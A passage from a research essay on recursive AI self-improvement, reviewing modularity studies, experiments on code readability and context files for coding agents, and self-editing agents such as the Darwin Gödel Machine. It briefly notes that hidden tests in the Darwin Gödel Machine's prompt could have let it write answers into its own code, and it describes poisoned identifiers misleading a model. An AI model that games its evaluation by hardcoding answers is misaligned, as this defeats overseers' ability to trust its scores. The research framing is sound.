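An exact calculation gives about half that. If q is the chance of interruption, a watchmaker has to add (1/(1 − q)^n − 1)/q parts on average before he gets n in a row. Simon's estimate is higher because it charges Hora five parts per attempt, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and take ten. The exact formula also shows how much the result depends on q:

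| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 |

With no interruptions, Hora is slightly slower, because joining the subassemblies is extra work. Modularity helps in this model only to the extent that interruptions destroy unfinished work.

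Simon calls the assumptions "not particularly realistic" and doesn't take the figure of 4,000 seriously. He thinks the model understates the advantage of subassemblies, because in nature large unstable assemblies are even harder to complete than the model implies. The model also assumes that the watch can be divided into stable pieces, that the pieces always fit, and that both designs keep time equally well. Both men are working from an existing design, so the parable is about assembling a watch, not finding a better one.

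Simon's second example is closer to self-improvement. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 100^10 combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 10 × 50 = 500 attempts, without knowing anything about how the lock works.

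Modularity helps blind search only if the evaluation can detect progress in one part at a time. If the safe's dials didn't click when set correctly, they would still turn independently, but the burglar would learn nothing until all ten were right. An agent that gets a single pass or fail for a long task is in much the same position.

Few real systems divide as cleanly as ten dials. Simon argues that many are "nearly decomposable": their parts behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each part depends only on the aggregate behavior of the others. He compares them to a building with well-insulated rooms, each split into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers calls the assumption of near-decomposability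 "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. In software, too, a change to one module can break another through a connection that nobody noticed.

### Evolving modular networks

Simulated evolution is a good test of modularity without understanding, because the program doesn't read the design or predict what a change will do. It starts with a population of random networks or circuits, copies the ones that perform best, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats.

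In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used such simulations to study goals that change in a modular way, so that each new goal combines the same subgoals differently. For example, a circuit might first have to report whether inputs A and B differ *and* inputs C and D differ, and later whether *either* pair differs. Networks that evolved under these changing goals became modular and adapted quickly when the goal changed, while those that evolved under a fixed goal became tangled and adapted more slowly. A plausible explanation is that frequent changes favour designs that can switch between goals with a few mutations, and those designs keep the two comparisons separate.

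More surprisingly, Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, found that in some cases a random population reached a given goal in dramatically fewer generations when the goal changed along the way. Modular changes gave the largest speedups. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals*, one large speedup came from repeatedly exchanging an OR for an AND in the goal. The researchers told Fullias, who interviewed them for *Varying Environments Can Speed Up Evolution*, that the speedup was larger for harder goals.

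Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found that circuits and simulated RNA molecules with this kind of history also adapted rapidly to new combinations of the old subgoals. Their random mutations tended to produce potentially useful changes. Earlier changes had raised the share of later ones that helped, which is a small case of getting better at improving. But the experimenters had designed the environment so that new goals reused the subgoals of earlier ones.

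In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved modular networks without changing the goal. Each network took input from an eight-pixel "retina" and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers across all 256 possible images. In the other, it also favoured networks with short connections, though this criterion applied only 25% of the time. Clune and colleagues ran each condition 50 times, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

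Penalizing connections raised the median modularity score from 0.18 to 0.42. This score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. In 56% of the runs with the penalty, the best network handled the left and right inputs in separate modules, which never happened without the penalty. The median network answered correctly for every image with the penalty and for 98% of images without it.

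Clune and colleagues then took 50 perfect networks from each condition and changed the task from "both sides" to "either side". The networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, and the others needed 65. When the task changed from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5. Modular networks therefore adapted about 20 times faster, although nothing in the simulation represented where the modules were.

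Modularity may not be the only cause of the networks' adaptability. The cost on connections still applied after the task changed, and it also produced networks with fewer nodes and connections, so evolution had fewer numbers to adjust. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, with modules inside larger modules, and that hierarchy improves adaptability even after controlling for modularity. In designed systems too, small size and hierarchy might therefore account for some of the ease of change that seems to come from modularity.

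### Failed replications and other limits

The 2005 result may be fragile. In 2022 a small group of AI safety researchers tried to reproduce the neural-network version and tentatively concluded that it did not replicate. They had trouble reconstructing some of the paper's outdated conventions and had not yet tried the logic-circuit version. Clune and colleagues saw modularity under changing goals in their own simulations, but the effect was weak when the goals changed slowly.

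Modularity also depends on the type of mutation. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that mutations that add random numbers to connection strengths do not lead to modularity except in special situations. Ordinary neural network training also adds small amounts to each weight, though it chooses them to reduce errors. We therefore shouldn't expect training to produce neat modules just because the task has separable parts.

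A changing environment does not reliably help either. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) compared changing and static environments in 105 experimental set-ups and found that the effect on the fitness populations reached varied between set-ups. Populations can also adapt without modules. In the host-parasite simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), networks produced innovations by becoming sensitive to mutation, and greater modularity did not evolve under any combination of parameters.

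Together, these studies support the fairly narrow claim that random changes adapt a network faster when the task has separable parts and the network's structure matches them. There is much weaker evidence that such a structure will appear by itself or that it is the only way to adapt quickly.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM searched for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. It used a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which topics to explore and rate how interesting the results were. AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics, and Lenat came to think that this was why it eventually ran out of discoveries. Its successor, EURISKO, was meant to apply the same method to its own heuristics, making it one of the first programs designed to improve its own method of improvement.

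This turned out to be much harder than Lenat had expected. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown explain the difficulty by re-examining why AM had succeeded. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and created new concepts by making small changes to these programs. Lisp fits elementary mathematics so well that a small change to a meaningful program often produced another meaningful one.

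For example, a short program can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items are equal and then applying the same test to the rest of each list. If a mutation deletes the check on the first items, the program instead tests whether the lists have the same length, a new and useful idea that leads towards the concept of number. The mutation needed no insight into lists, because the program was written in a notation where deleting one part was enough to produce a good concept.

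Random changes to mathematical concepts helped reasonably often, but the same method almost never improved heuristics written in Lisp. A heuristic, meaning a rule about how to do research, took a long piece of code, and a random change to that code usually produced nonsense.

Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), tried to restore the fit with a new notation that split each heuristic into many slots. Each slot held a short entry, such as when the rule applies, what it does or what new tasks it proposes. Take the rule "if a concept has very few examples, try a more general version of it". Changing only the condition, from "very few" to "very many", gives a rule that is probably bad but still makes sense. Changing the action as well, to "try a more specific version", gives a good one. Slots made the rules more modular and made small changes more likely to be meaningful. The second effect matters more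 for Lenat and Brown's explanation, because a program can have clean divisions and still use a notation in which almost every small edit is meaningless.

Lenat applied EURISKO to eight domains, including the design of fleets for a naval-style war game set in space, where its fleets won a national tournament. But Lenat guided the program heavily, regularly inspecting its output and weeding out unpromising ideas, and attributed the tournament win roughly 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. Readable rules made this supervision possible, so part of EURISKO's speed may have come from a human who understood its design.

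Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote that people had to engineer a suitable representation for each new domain. If so, EURISKO could not do the most important step in its own improvement. Dietterich also called AM a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that could have identified the causes of its successes and failures. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

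Nobody ran EURISKO with and without slots on the same problems, so Lenat and Brown's account is only a plausible diagnosis by people who knew the programs well. The evolution simulations are better evidence on this point because they at least compare populations that differ in one condition.

### Better changes and better choices

Modularity and understanding both reduce the number of failed candidates. Modularity raises the share of possible changes that would help, and understanding lets the system choose which changes to try.

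A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a random change has a 10% chance of improving the part it targets, and a 10% chance of breaking each other part it touches. In a tangled design, where it touches 20 other parts, it helps overall with probability 0.1 × 0.9^20, or about 1.2%. In a modular design, where it touches 2, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9^2, or 8.1%. Now add a reader who recognises three quarters of the bad changes and never rejects a good one. The average number of tests for each improvement is then:

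| | Tangled design | Modular design |
|---|---|---|
| No reader | 82 | 12 |
| With a reader | 21 | 4 |

These numbers are made up, but they show that modularity and a good enough reader can each speed up a system without the other. The reader in this model is equally good with both designs. In practice, a modular design is probably easier to read, because predicting the effect of a change means checking 2 other parts instead of 20. An experiment that compares clean code with messy code will therefore usually measure the combined effect of modularity and better understanding.

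EURISKO also combined random change with selection. Its heuristics proposed plausible moves and ruled out implausible ones, which is a crude form of understanding. In work on chip design, one week-long run found a compact memory circuit by luck. In a later experiment, EURISKO used a body of design rules, and one that favoured symmetry led almost immediately to a small device that computed two logical functions at once. Because the runs found different devices, comparing them gives only a hint of how much selection can add to random change.

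The size of these effects in toy systems, including the factor of 20 that Clune and colleagues found, is a poor guide to how fast a large model would learn if it were more modular. The retina networks had at most 129 adjustable numbers, and scoring one on every possible image took about a thousandth of a second. The experimenters also knew that the task split into a left half and a right half, whereas nobody knows how to divide "being a better researcher" into parts. Modern training does not rely on random mutation, so a network can improve quickly even if its parts are highly interdependent.

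An agent's scaffold is closer to the toy case, because an edit to code either works or fails and can break a function far from the change. But a coding model reads the code before proposing an edit, so it may already avoid many of the failures that modularity prevents in a blind search.

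## Experiments on readable and documented code

A coding agent reads code before changing it, so messy code might slow it down even when the edit itself is easy. Several research groups have tested this by keeping the agent and the task the same and varying the code. The researchers always specified what the agent should build or fix, so the results show how efficiently and successfully agents make a given change. They don't show whether readable code also helps an agent find changes worth making.

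Agents' results vary with the codebase. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a public project) take to resolve. But repositories also differ in size, tests and maintainers, so this figure may have little to do with readability.

### Clean and messy versions of the same program

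Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, removed those differences by building six "minimal pairs", each made up of two versions of one repository that behave the same but differ in how clean the code is. They measured messiness by the number of quality-rule violations found by SonarQube, a code-scanning tool. Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube.

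For three of the pairs, AI agents took clean private code from SonarSource and made it worse by duplicating logic, merging helper functions into the functions that called them, and adding code that never runs. For the other three, agents took public projects and fixed the problems that SonarQube had flagged, sometimes splitting up functions of more than 200 lines. The agents reran each project's tests while they worked to check that its behaviour had not changed. The messy versions had about 4 to 53 times as many violations as the clean ones. Using private code also prevents memorization from affecting the results, because the model under test cannot have seen that code in training.

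Trivedi and Schmitt then prepared 33 tasks. In one, the agent has to make the program record which stage of a job launch failed, so that operators can see it on a dashboard. The task descriptions don't mention any files or functions, so the agent has to find the right code itself. Hidden tests check only the program's outward behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

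The agent did about as well on clean code as on messy code, passing 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On clean code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens (the word fragments that language models process), wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret the drop in revisits as less uncertainty about its earlier edits.

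In the formula (c + e) / p, this reduces c, the resources needed to propose and implement a candidate. If evaluation takes most of the resources (c = 1, e = 9, p = 0.05), a 7.5% reduction in c means that an improvement takes 198.5 units of resources instead of 200. If implementation takes most of them (c = 9, e = 1, with the same p), it takes 186.5. Neither saving would change the pace of self-improvement much.

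The average hides a difference between types of task:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Input tokens on clean code | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one complex "hotspot" | 13 | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Controls, where both versions have the same code | 6 | +3.8% | −75.0% |

The last figure in the table comes from three re-reads on a single task. The other rows suggest that clean code helps mainly when a change spans multiple modules. Cleaning up a hotspot usually means splitting one huge function into many small ones, which moves the complexity without removing it. After this kind of cleanup, the agent opened 11% more files to follow the same logic.

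Two of the tasks show when splitting functions helps. In a library for analysing Java programs, the clean version replaced two functions of several hundred lines with short ones that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In a job-scheduling system, the cleanup added helpers around the central launch function but left the function itself unchanged. The agent read 8% more tokens because it had more code to look through and the relevant part was no easier to find.

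The evidence for the token savings is not very strong. On the control tasks, where both versions had the same code, usage still differed by 3.8%, more than half the size of the overall effect. Across ten attempts at the same task on the same version, the highest token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. Leaving out the controls, the clean version used fewer tokens on 16 tasks and more on 11. If neither version had an advantage, the clean one would still use fewer tokens on at least 16 of the 27 tasks about 22% of the time. The drop in returns to edited files is more convincing because it appeared in all six pairs. Trivedi and Schmitt also checked whether comments explained the savings by evening out the comments between the versions in four pairs. The savings remained in the pairs that already had them and appeared in the two pairs whose comments had differed most.

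SonarSource sells code-quality tools, so it has an interest in finding that clean code helps, and its researchers chose the repositories, built both versions and wrote the tasks. The unchanged pass rate is more believable because it doesn't serve the company's interest.

### Refactoring without tests

A study by CodeScene, another company that sells code-quality tools, and researchers at Lund University did find an effect on success. For *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems. Half were "healthy", meaning they scored at least 9 on CodeScene's own metric, which rates how easily people can understand code on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers asked language models to refactor each solution, or reorganize its code without changing what it does, and then ran tests to see whether it still worked.

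| Model | Healthy code still works | Unhealthy code still works |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4 32B | 60.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 46.5% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The differences for the five mid-sized models are statistically significant. Those for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code are not, but Borg and colleagues tested these on only 1,000 files to save money. For Sonnet, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 7-point advantage for healthy code to a 2-point advantage for unhealthy code, so the effect could be zero or nearly as large as Qwen's.

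The healthy and unhealthy files in this experiment are different programs, not two versions of the same one. A contestant may have written tangled code because the problem was hard, and a model might then break it for the same reason. Borg and colleagues only included solutions of 60 to 120 lines, which controls for size but not difficulty. Their metric is also a weak guide to individual files. Even combined with program length and the model's uncertainty about the text, it was only slightly better than chance at predicting which refactorings would fail.

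Claude Code's failure rate was low partly because it made cautious changes. In most cases it renamed variables and tidied the layout, leaving the health score unchanged in more than 60% of its successful refactorings.

The two experiments' results on success may differ because the models could do different things after making an edit. Borg and colleagues' models had to rewrite a file without running it, and even Claude Code had no access to a command line. Trivedi and Schmitt's agent could build the project, run its existing tests and go back to fix mistakes. An agent like that can make up for messy code with extra work, so messy code increases the resources it uses instead of lowering its pass rate.

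### Names and misleading clues

Much of code's readability comes from the names programmers choose. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues replaced the names in programs with uninformative ones and changed nothing else. Given a Minesweeper program with its original names, GPT-4o correctly described the game and its winning conditions. When the names were replaced, it described the code line by line, with updates to a grid and counts of neighbours, and never identified the game.

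On a collection of similar classes, GPT-4o's score for summarizing the code fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. Scores barely changed on contest programs, where most variables have names like *n* and *s* anyway. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, so the exact scores may be unreliable. But the drop is unsurprising, because a name often describes the purpose of a piece of code, which may not be stated anywhere else in the program.

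Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which does not depend on the names. Surprisingly, first-attempt accuracy still fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the contest programs. They think that familiar names help a model recall similar code from its training, so some of what looks like reasoning about the program is memory. If so, readable names might help an agent less with an unusual design of its own than with a textbook algorithm.

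Names can also be wrong. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructing readable code from deliberately scrambled code. When the scrambled code contained plausible but false names, the model kept them. The paper also cites earlier work in which misleading names harmed small code models more than random strings did. A self-improving system that relied on old names and comments could likewise misunderstand parts whose function had since changed.

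Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, used similar edits to test agents that work with whole repositories. They wrote 14 kinds of edit that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Some are ordinary, such as swapping the two branches of a condition. Others add decoys, such as an unused function named after a term in the bug report, so that an agent searching for the term finds dead code. They applied a random mixture of these edits to each altered repository.

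The experiment covered four models in two scaffolds on 54 tasks from two SWE-bench collections, giving 16 combinations of model, scaffold and collection. Tampering with the code lowered success by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was significant in 6 of the 16 combinations. Token use rose by up to 23%, sometimes with little change in success. When there was no limit on how many files received decoys, agents often noticed the tampering and used version control to restore the original code, an option that a model reading a single snippet doesn't have.

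### Context files

Many programmers now also write documentation for agents. A file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, typically gives an overview of the repository, commands for building and testing it, and style rules. More than 60,000 public repositories contain one. The file gives the agent a description of code it can already access.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help coding agents. They used 300 SWE-bench tasks and 138 new ones from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written context files. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks with and without the files.

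Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences is statistically significant (p = 0.87, 0.37 and 0.21), but the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The model-written files also increased costs by 20% on the SWE-bench tasks and 23% on the new ones, and the developers' files increased them by up to 19%.

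The files changed what the agents did. Agents used the packaging tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which accounts for much of the extra cost. The overviews did not reduce the number of steps agents took to reach a file that needed changing, probably because an agent can discover a repository's layout with a few searches.

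Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller experiment with 288 scored attempts at 17 tasks from three repositories. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. They worked with no context file, with the full file in every prompt, or with a set of wiki pages that they could consult. The share of attempts that passed was:

| Agent | No file | Full file | Wiki pages |
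|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

This agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' result but adds little statistical evidence. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it knew the relevant rule but connected the check wrongly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked skill at implementation, not facts about the repository. When the two agents retried two of these tasks, adding the real context file never turned a failure into a pass.

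Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files made work more expensive for every agent. In Khatri's experiment, however, Codex used about the same number of tool calls and tokens with or without context, and Claude Code finished about 24% faster with context on one repository. That repository's context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file, and 1.67 times with the wiki page.

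The speedup comes from only five tasks and is not statistically significant, but the mechanism makes sense. The file contained a fact that the agent could otherwise learn only by waiting for slow tests, so it reduced e, the resources needed for evaluation, whereas an overview only gives the agent more to read. Khatri instead suggests that results in this area conflict because tasks of middling difficulty for one agent are too easy or too hard for another. But Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment as a test of Claude agents, when it also included Codex and Qwen Code. Differences in what the files contain seem at least as likely to explain the conflicting results.

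### Code that agents inherit from themselves

A self-improving system has to build on its own earlier work, so its code needs to stay workable over many rounds. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes when an agent keeps extending a program it wrote from scratch. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes, so an agent that built assumptions about Python into every function will have a lot to rewrite.

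The two measures of code quality are verbosity and erosion. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in functions that are already complex.

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

where CC(f) is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120. Ten small functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each also have a combined mass of 120. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 50%.

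Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. No model completed any problem with every test passing. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. The models' code averaged 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.34 in 473 public Python repositories, and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.19.

Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs as in the public repositories. This comparison is less reliable because a stage in the benchmark adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a step in a repository's history may change a few lines of a large old one.

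Instructions to write cleaner code helped at the start but mostly did not stop the decline. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The share of stages where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, so tidier code did not bring better results on this benchmark, at least when it came from a prompt.

The cost of each stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. Eroded code may have contributed, but by then the programs were also larger and had more requirements. To isolate the effect of inherited code, researchers need to give the same agent the same task on two different starting codebases.

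*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted each later task twice, once on code with the human developers' earlier changes and once on code with its own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

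Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own changes (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both groups started from the same code, the agents who would go on to build on their own changes did 1.8 points better, so chance is unlikely to explain the 5.6-point gap. When success also required passing all the tests from earlier tasks, the gap grew to 14.0 points (19.6% for agents building on their own changes, 33.6% for the others).

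Most of this loss came from the agents' own earlier mistakes. In 68% of cases, the code that an agent inherited from itself already failed tests from an earlier task. The agent could not see these tests, so it had no direct way to know about the failures. Only 1.9% of these cases ended with every test passing.

In one sequence, the agent had to let a program read its input from a string. The agent's code split the string into lines but dropped the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent found its own code, copied the method and failed again. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developer's version.

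The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests. After excluding tasks that the earlier changes had already solved, Pan and colleagues found that agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). The size and complexity of the earlier changes did not predict when an agent's own code would hinder it, and neither did four other properties they measured. However, they had only 36 such cases, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

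Erosion may still do harm. The median repository had only 1,744 lines, the median developer change was 17 lines, and each sequence stopped after three tasks. A few small edits can hardly produce the kind of mess that Trivedi and Schmitt built deliberately or that Orlanski and colleagues observed in longer runs. One failure also suggests that damage can take several tasks to appear. An agent updating a module for a newer version of Python fixed only the lines that its task used, while the developer defined the missing names once for the whole module. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next, but later code relied on those names, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests.

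Over short sequences, then, undetected faults hinder agents much more than untidy code does. This matters for agents that edit their own scaffold, because a fault that their evaluation misses becomes part of the system that makes the next edit.

### Whether stronger models need legible code less

Borg and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 broke 17% fewer healthy files than unhealthy ones, while the mid-sized models broke 15% to 31% fewer. The absolute gap between healthy and unhealthy code was under 3 percentage points for Sonnet and 9 to 15 for the mid-sized models, but a model that seldom fails has less room for a large gap. The estimate for Sonnet is imprecise, but it gives no reason to think that legibility had stopped mattering.

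Other comparisons gave mixed results. Mahmud and colleagues found that a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5 could lose more from their rewrites than weaker models in the same scaffold. The models' order also changed with the scaffold. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in a simple scaffold and the most fragile in another. In Le and colleagues' summarizing test, GPT-4o had one of the highest scores on the original code and lost the most when the names were removed.

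The clearest case of a weaker model gaining more comes from changing the tools instead of the code. In *CODESTRUCT*, a paper from Amazon Web Services, Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) let agents read and replace whole functions by name. Agents usually edit code by giving line numbers or quoting the exact text to replace, and a small mistake in either makes the edit fail. With the new tools, most of the six models solved 1.2% to 5.0% more SWE-bench tasks and used 12% to 38% fewer tokens. GPT-5-nano, a small model, improved by 20.8 percentage points, mostly because the share of its attempts that ended without a patch fell from 46.6% to 7.2%.

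So a strong model probably needs less help with the mechanics of editing, but the evidence does not show that readable code becomes steadily less valuable as models improve. None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Stronger agents also take on larger programs, which take more work to read in full, and that could offset their greater skill.

### From messy code to weights

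These experiments compare fairly readable code with less readable code. Even the messiest version is written in a programming language with known rules and divided into named functions, and an agent can search it, run one part separately, or change a line and see what happens. Kim and colleagues' tools let an agent ask for a function by name, which requires named functions that a weights file doesn't have.

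The 7% to 8% saving in tokens is therefore not an estimate of what a system would gain from having a design of readable code instead of weights, where the gap in legibility is far larger. Removing names makes code slightly more like weights, and it had larger effects in Le and colleagues' tests, but a program with meaningless names still has readable instructions that run in a known order.

A larger gap in legibility does not necessarily produce a larger gap in speed. An agent editing a scaffold has to find the right place in the code and decide what to write there, so unreadable code directly obstructs its work. But training improves a network without anybody reading its weights. The effect of cleaning up a scaffold is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would gain from being able to read a network.

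## Agents that rewrite their own code and test the result

To improve itself, an agent has to find worthwhile changes as well as implement them. Since 2023, several research groups have built agents that edit their own scaffold and judge each new version by its results on benchmark tasks. The original Gödel machine design instead required a proof that a change would be beneficial.

In Zelikman and colleagues' Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), a program uses a language model to write solutions, and the quality of those solutions guides revisions to the program itself. Gödel Agent, by Yin and colleagues, solves tasks and changes its own code while it runs. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison released in 2025, edits its own repository and always builds on its best version so far. Its score on a subset of SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%.

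### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a deliberately simple agent. It consisted of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running shell commands, and an editing tool that could only show or overwrite a whole file. The system keeps an archive of working versions, which at first contains only this agent, and repeats five steps:

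1. **Choose a parent.** The system draws an agent at random from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, the patch it wrote and the test results. It lists possible improvements, picks one and describes it in the form of a GitHub issue.
3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, with its own repository as the code to change.
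4. **Test the child.** The new agent first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% and ranks among the top two, it attempts another 140.
5. **Archive the child.** Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In the first step, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

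w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the system still picks weak agents occasionally.

People supplied part of the diagnosis by writing a guide to the repository, which is included in the prompt for o1. The guide explains what each folder is for, what format every tool must follow, and which mistakes to avoid, such as loops that might never end. The prompt also includes the hidden tests for the failed task. These tests could have let the system write the answers into its own code, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the changes.

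After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked for solvability, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% when tested with o3-mini. The system had given itself tools to view a range of lines and replace specific text. It had also begun attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt.

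The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost roughly $350, and about 41 of the 80 children were tested on that many, so these tests cost about $14,000 in total. Evaluation (e in the formula (c + e) / p) therefore made up most of the cost, and making the code easier to edit would have saved little. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) tries to reduce the cost of evaluation by having a model judge candidates before any task evaluation finishes.

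### What the ablations removed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The scores below come from subsets of each benchmark, and the last column is the share of new agents that could still edit code in the SWE-bench runs.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Working children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
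| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

In the second row, improved agents no longer make the edits, which removes recursion. The score still rose from 20% to 39%, so almost two thirds of the full system's gain didn't require it to get better at improving itself. The other 11 points are consistent with recursion, as is the full system's higher share of working children. But the version without self-improvement cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system, probably in part because fewer of its children reached the longer tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but did not repeat the ablations.

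Without an archive, every version after a bad edit builds on that edit. The archive also lets the system build on agents that aren't its best so far. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that always built on its best agent would have abandoned them.

These ablations change which agent makes the edits and which agent the system edits. They leave o1's diagnostic step in place, so they cannot show how much the diagnosis contributes.

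### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this on finished runs by comparing the score used to choose each agent with the best score among its descendants. A high score was a poor guide to later improvement. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA, and on Polyglot it was 0.38 and 0.27 respectively.

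Their own system estimates an agent's promise from its whole lineage, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

promise = tests passed by the lineage / tests taken by the lineage

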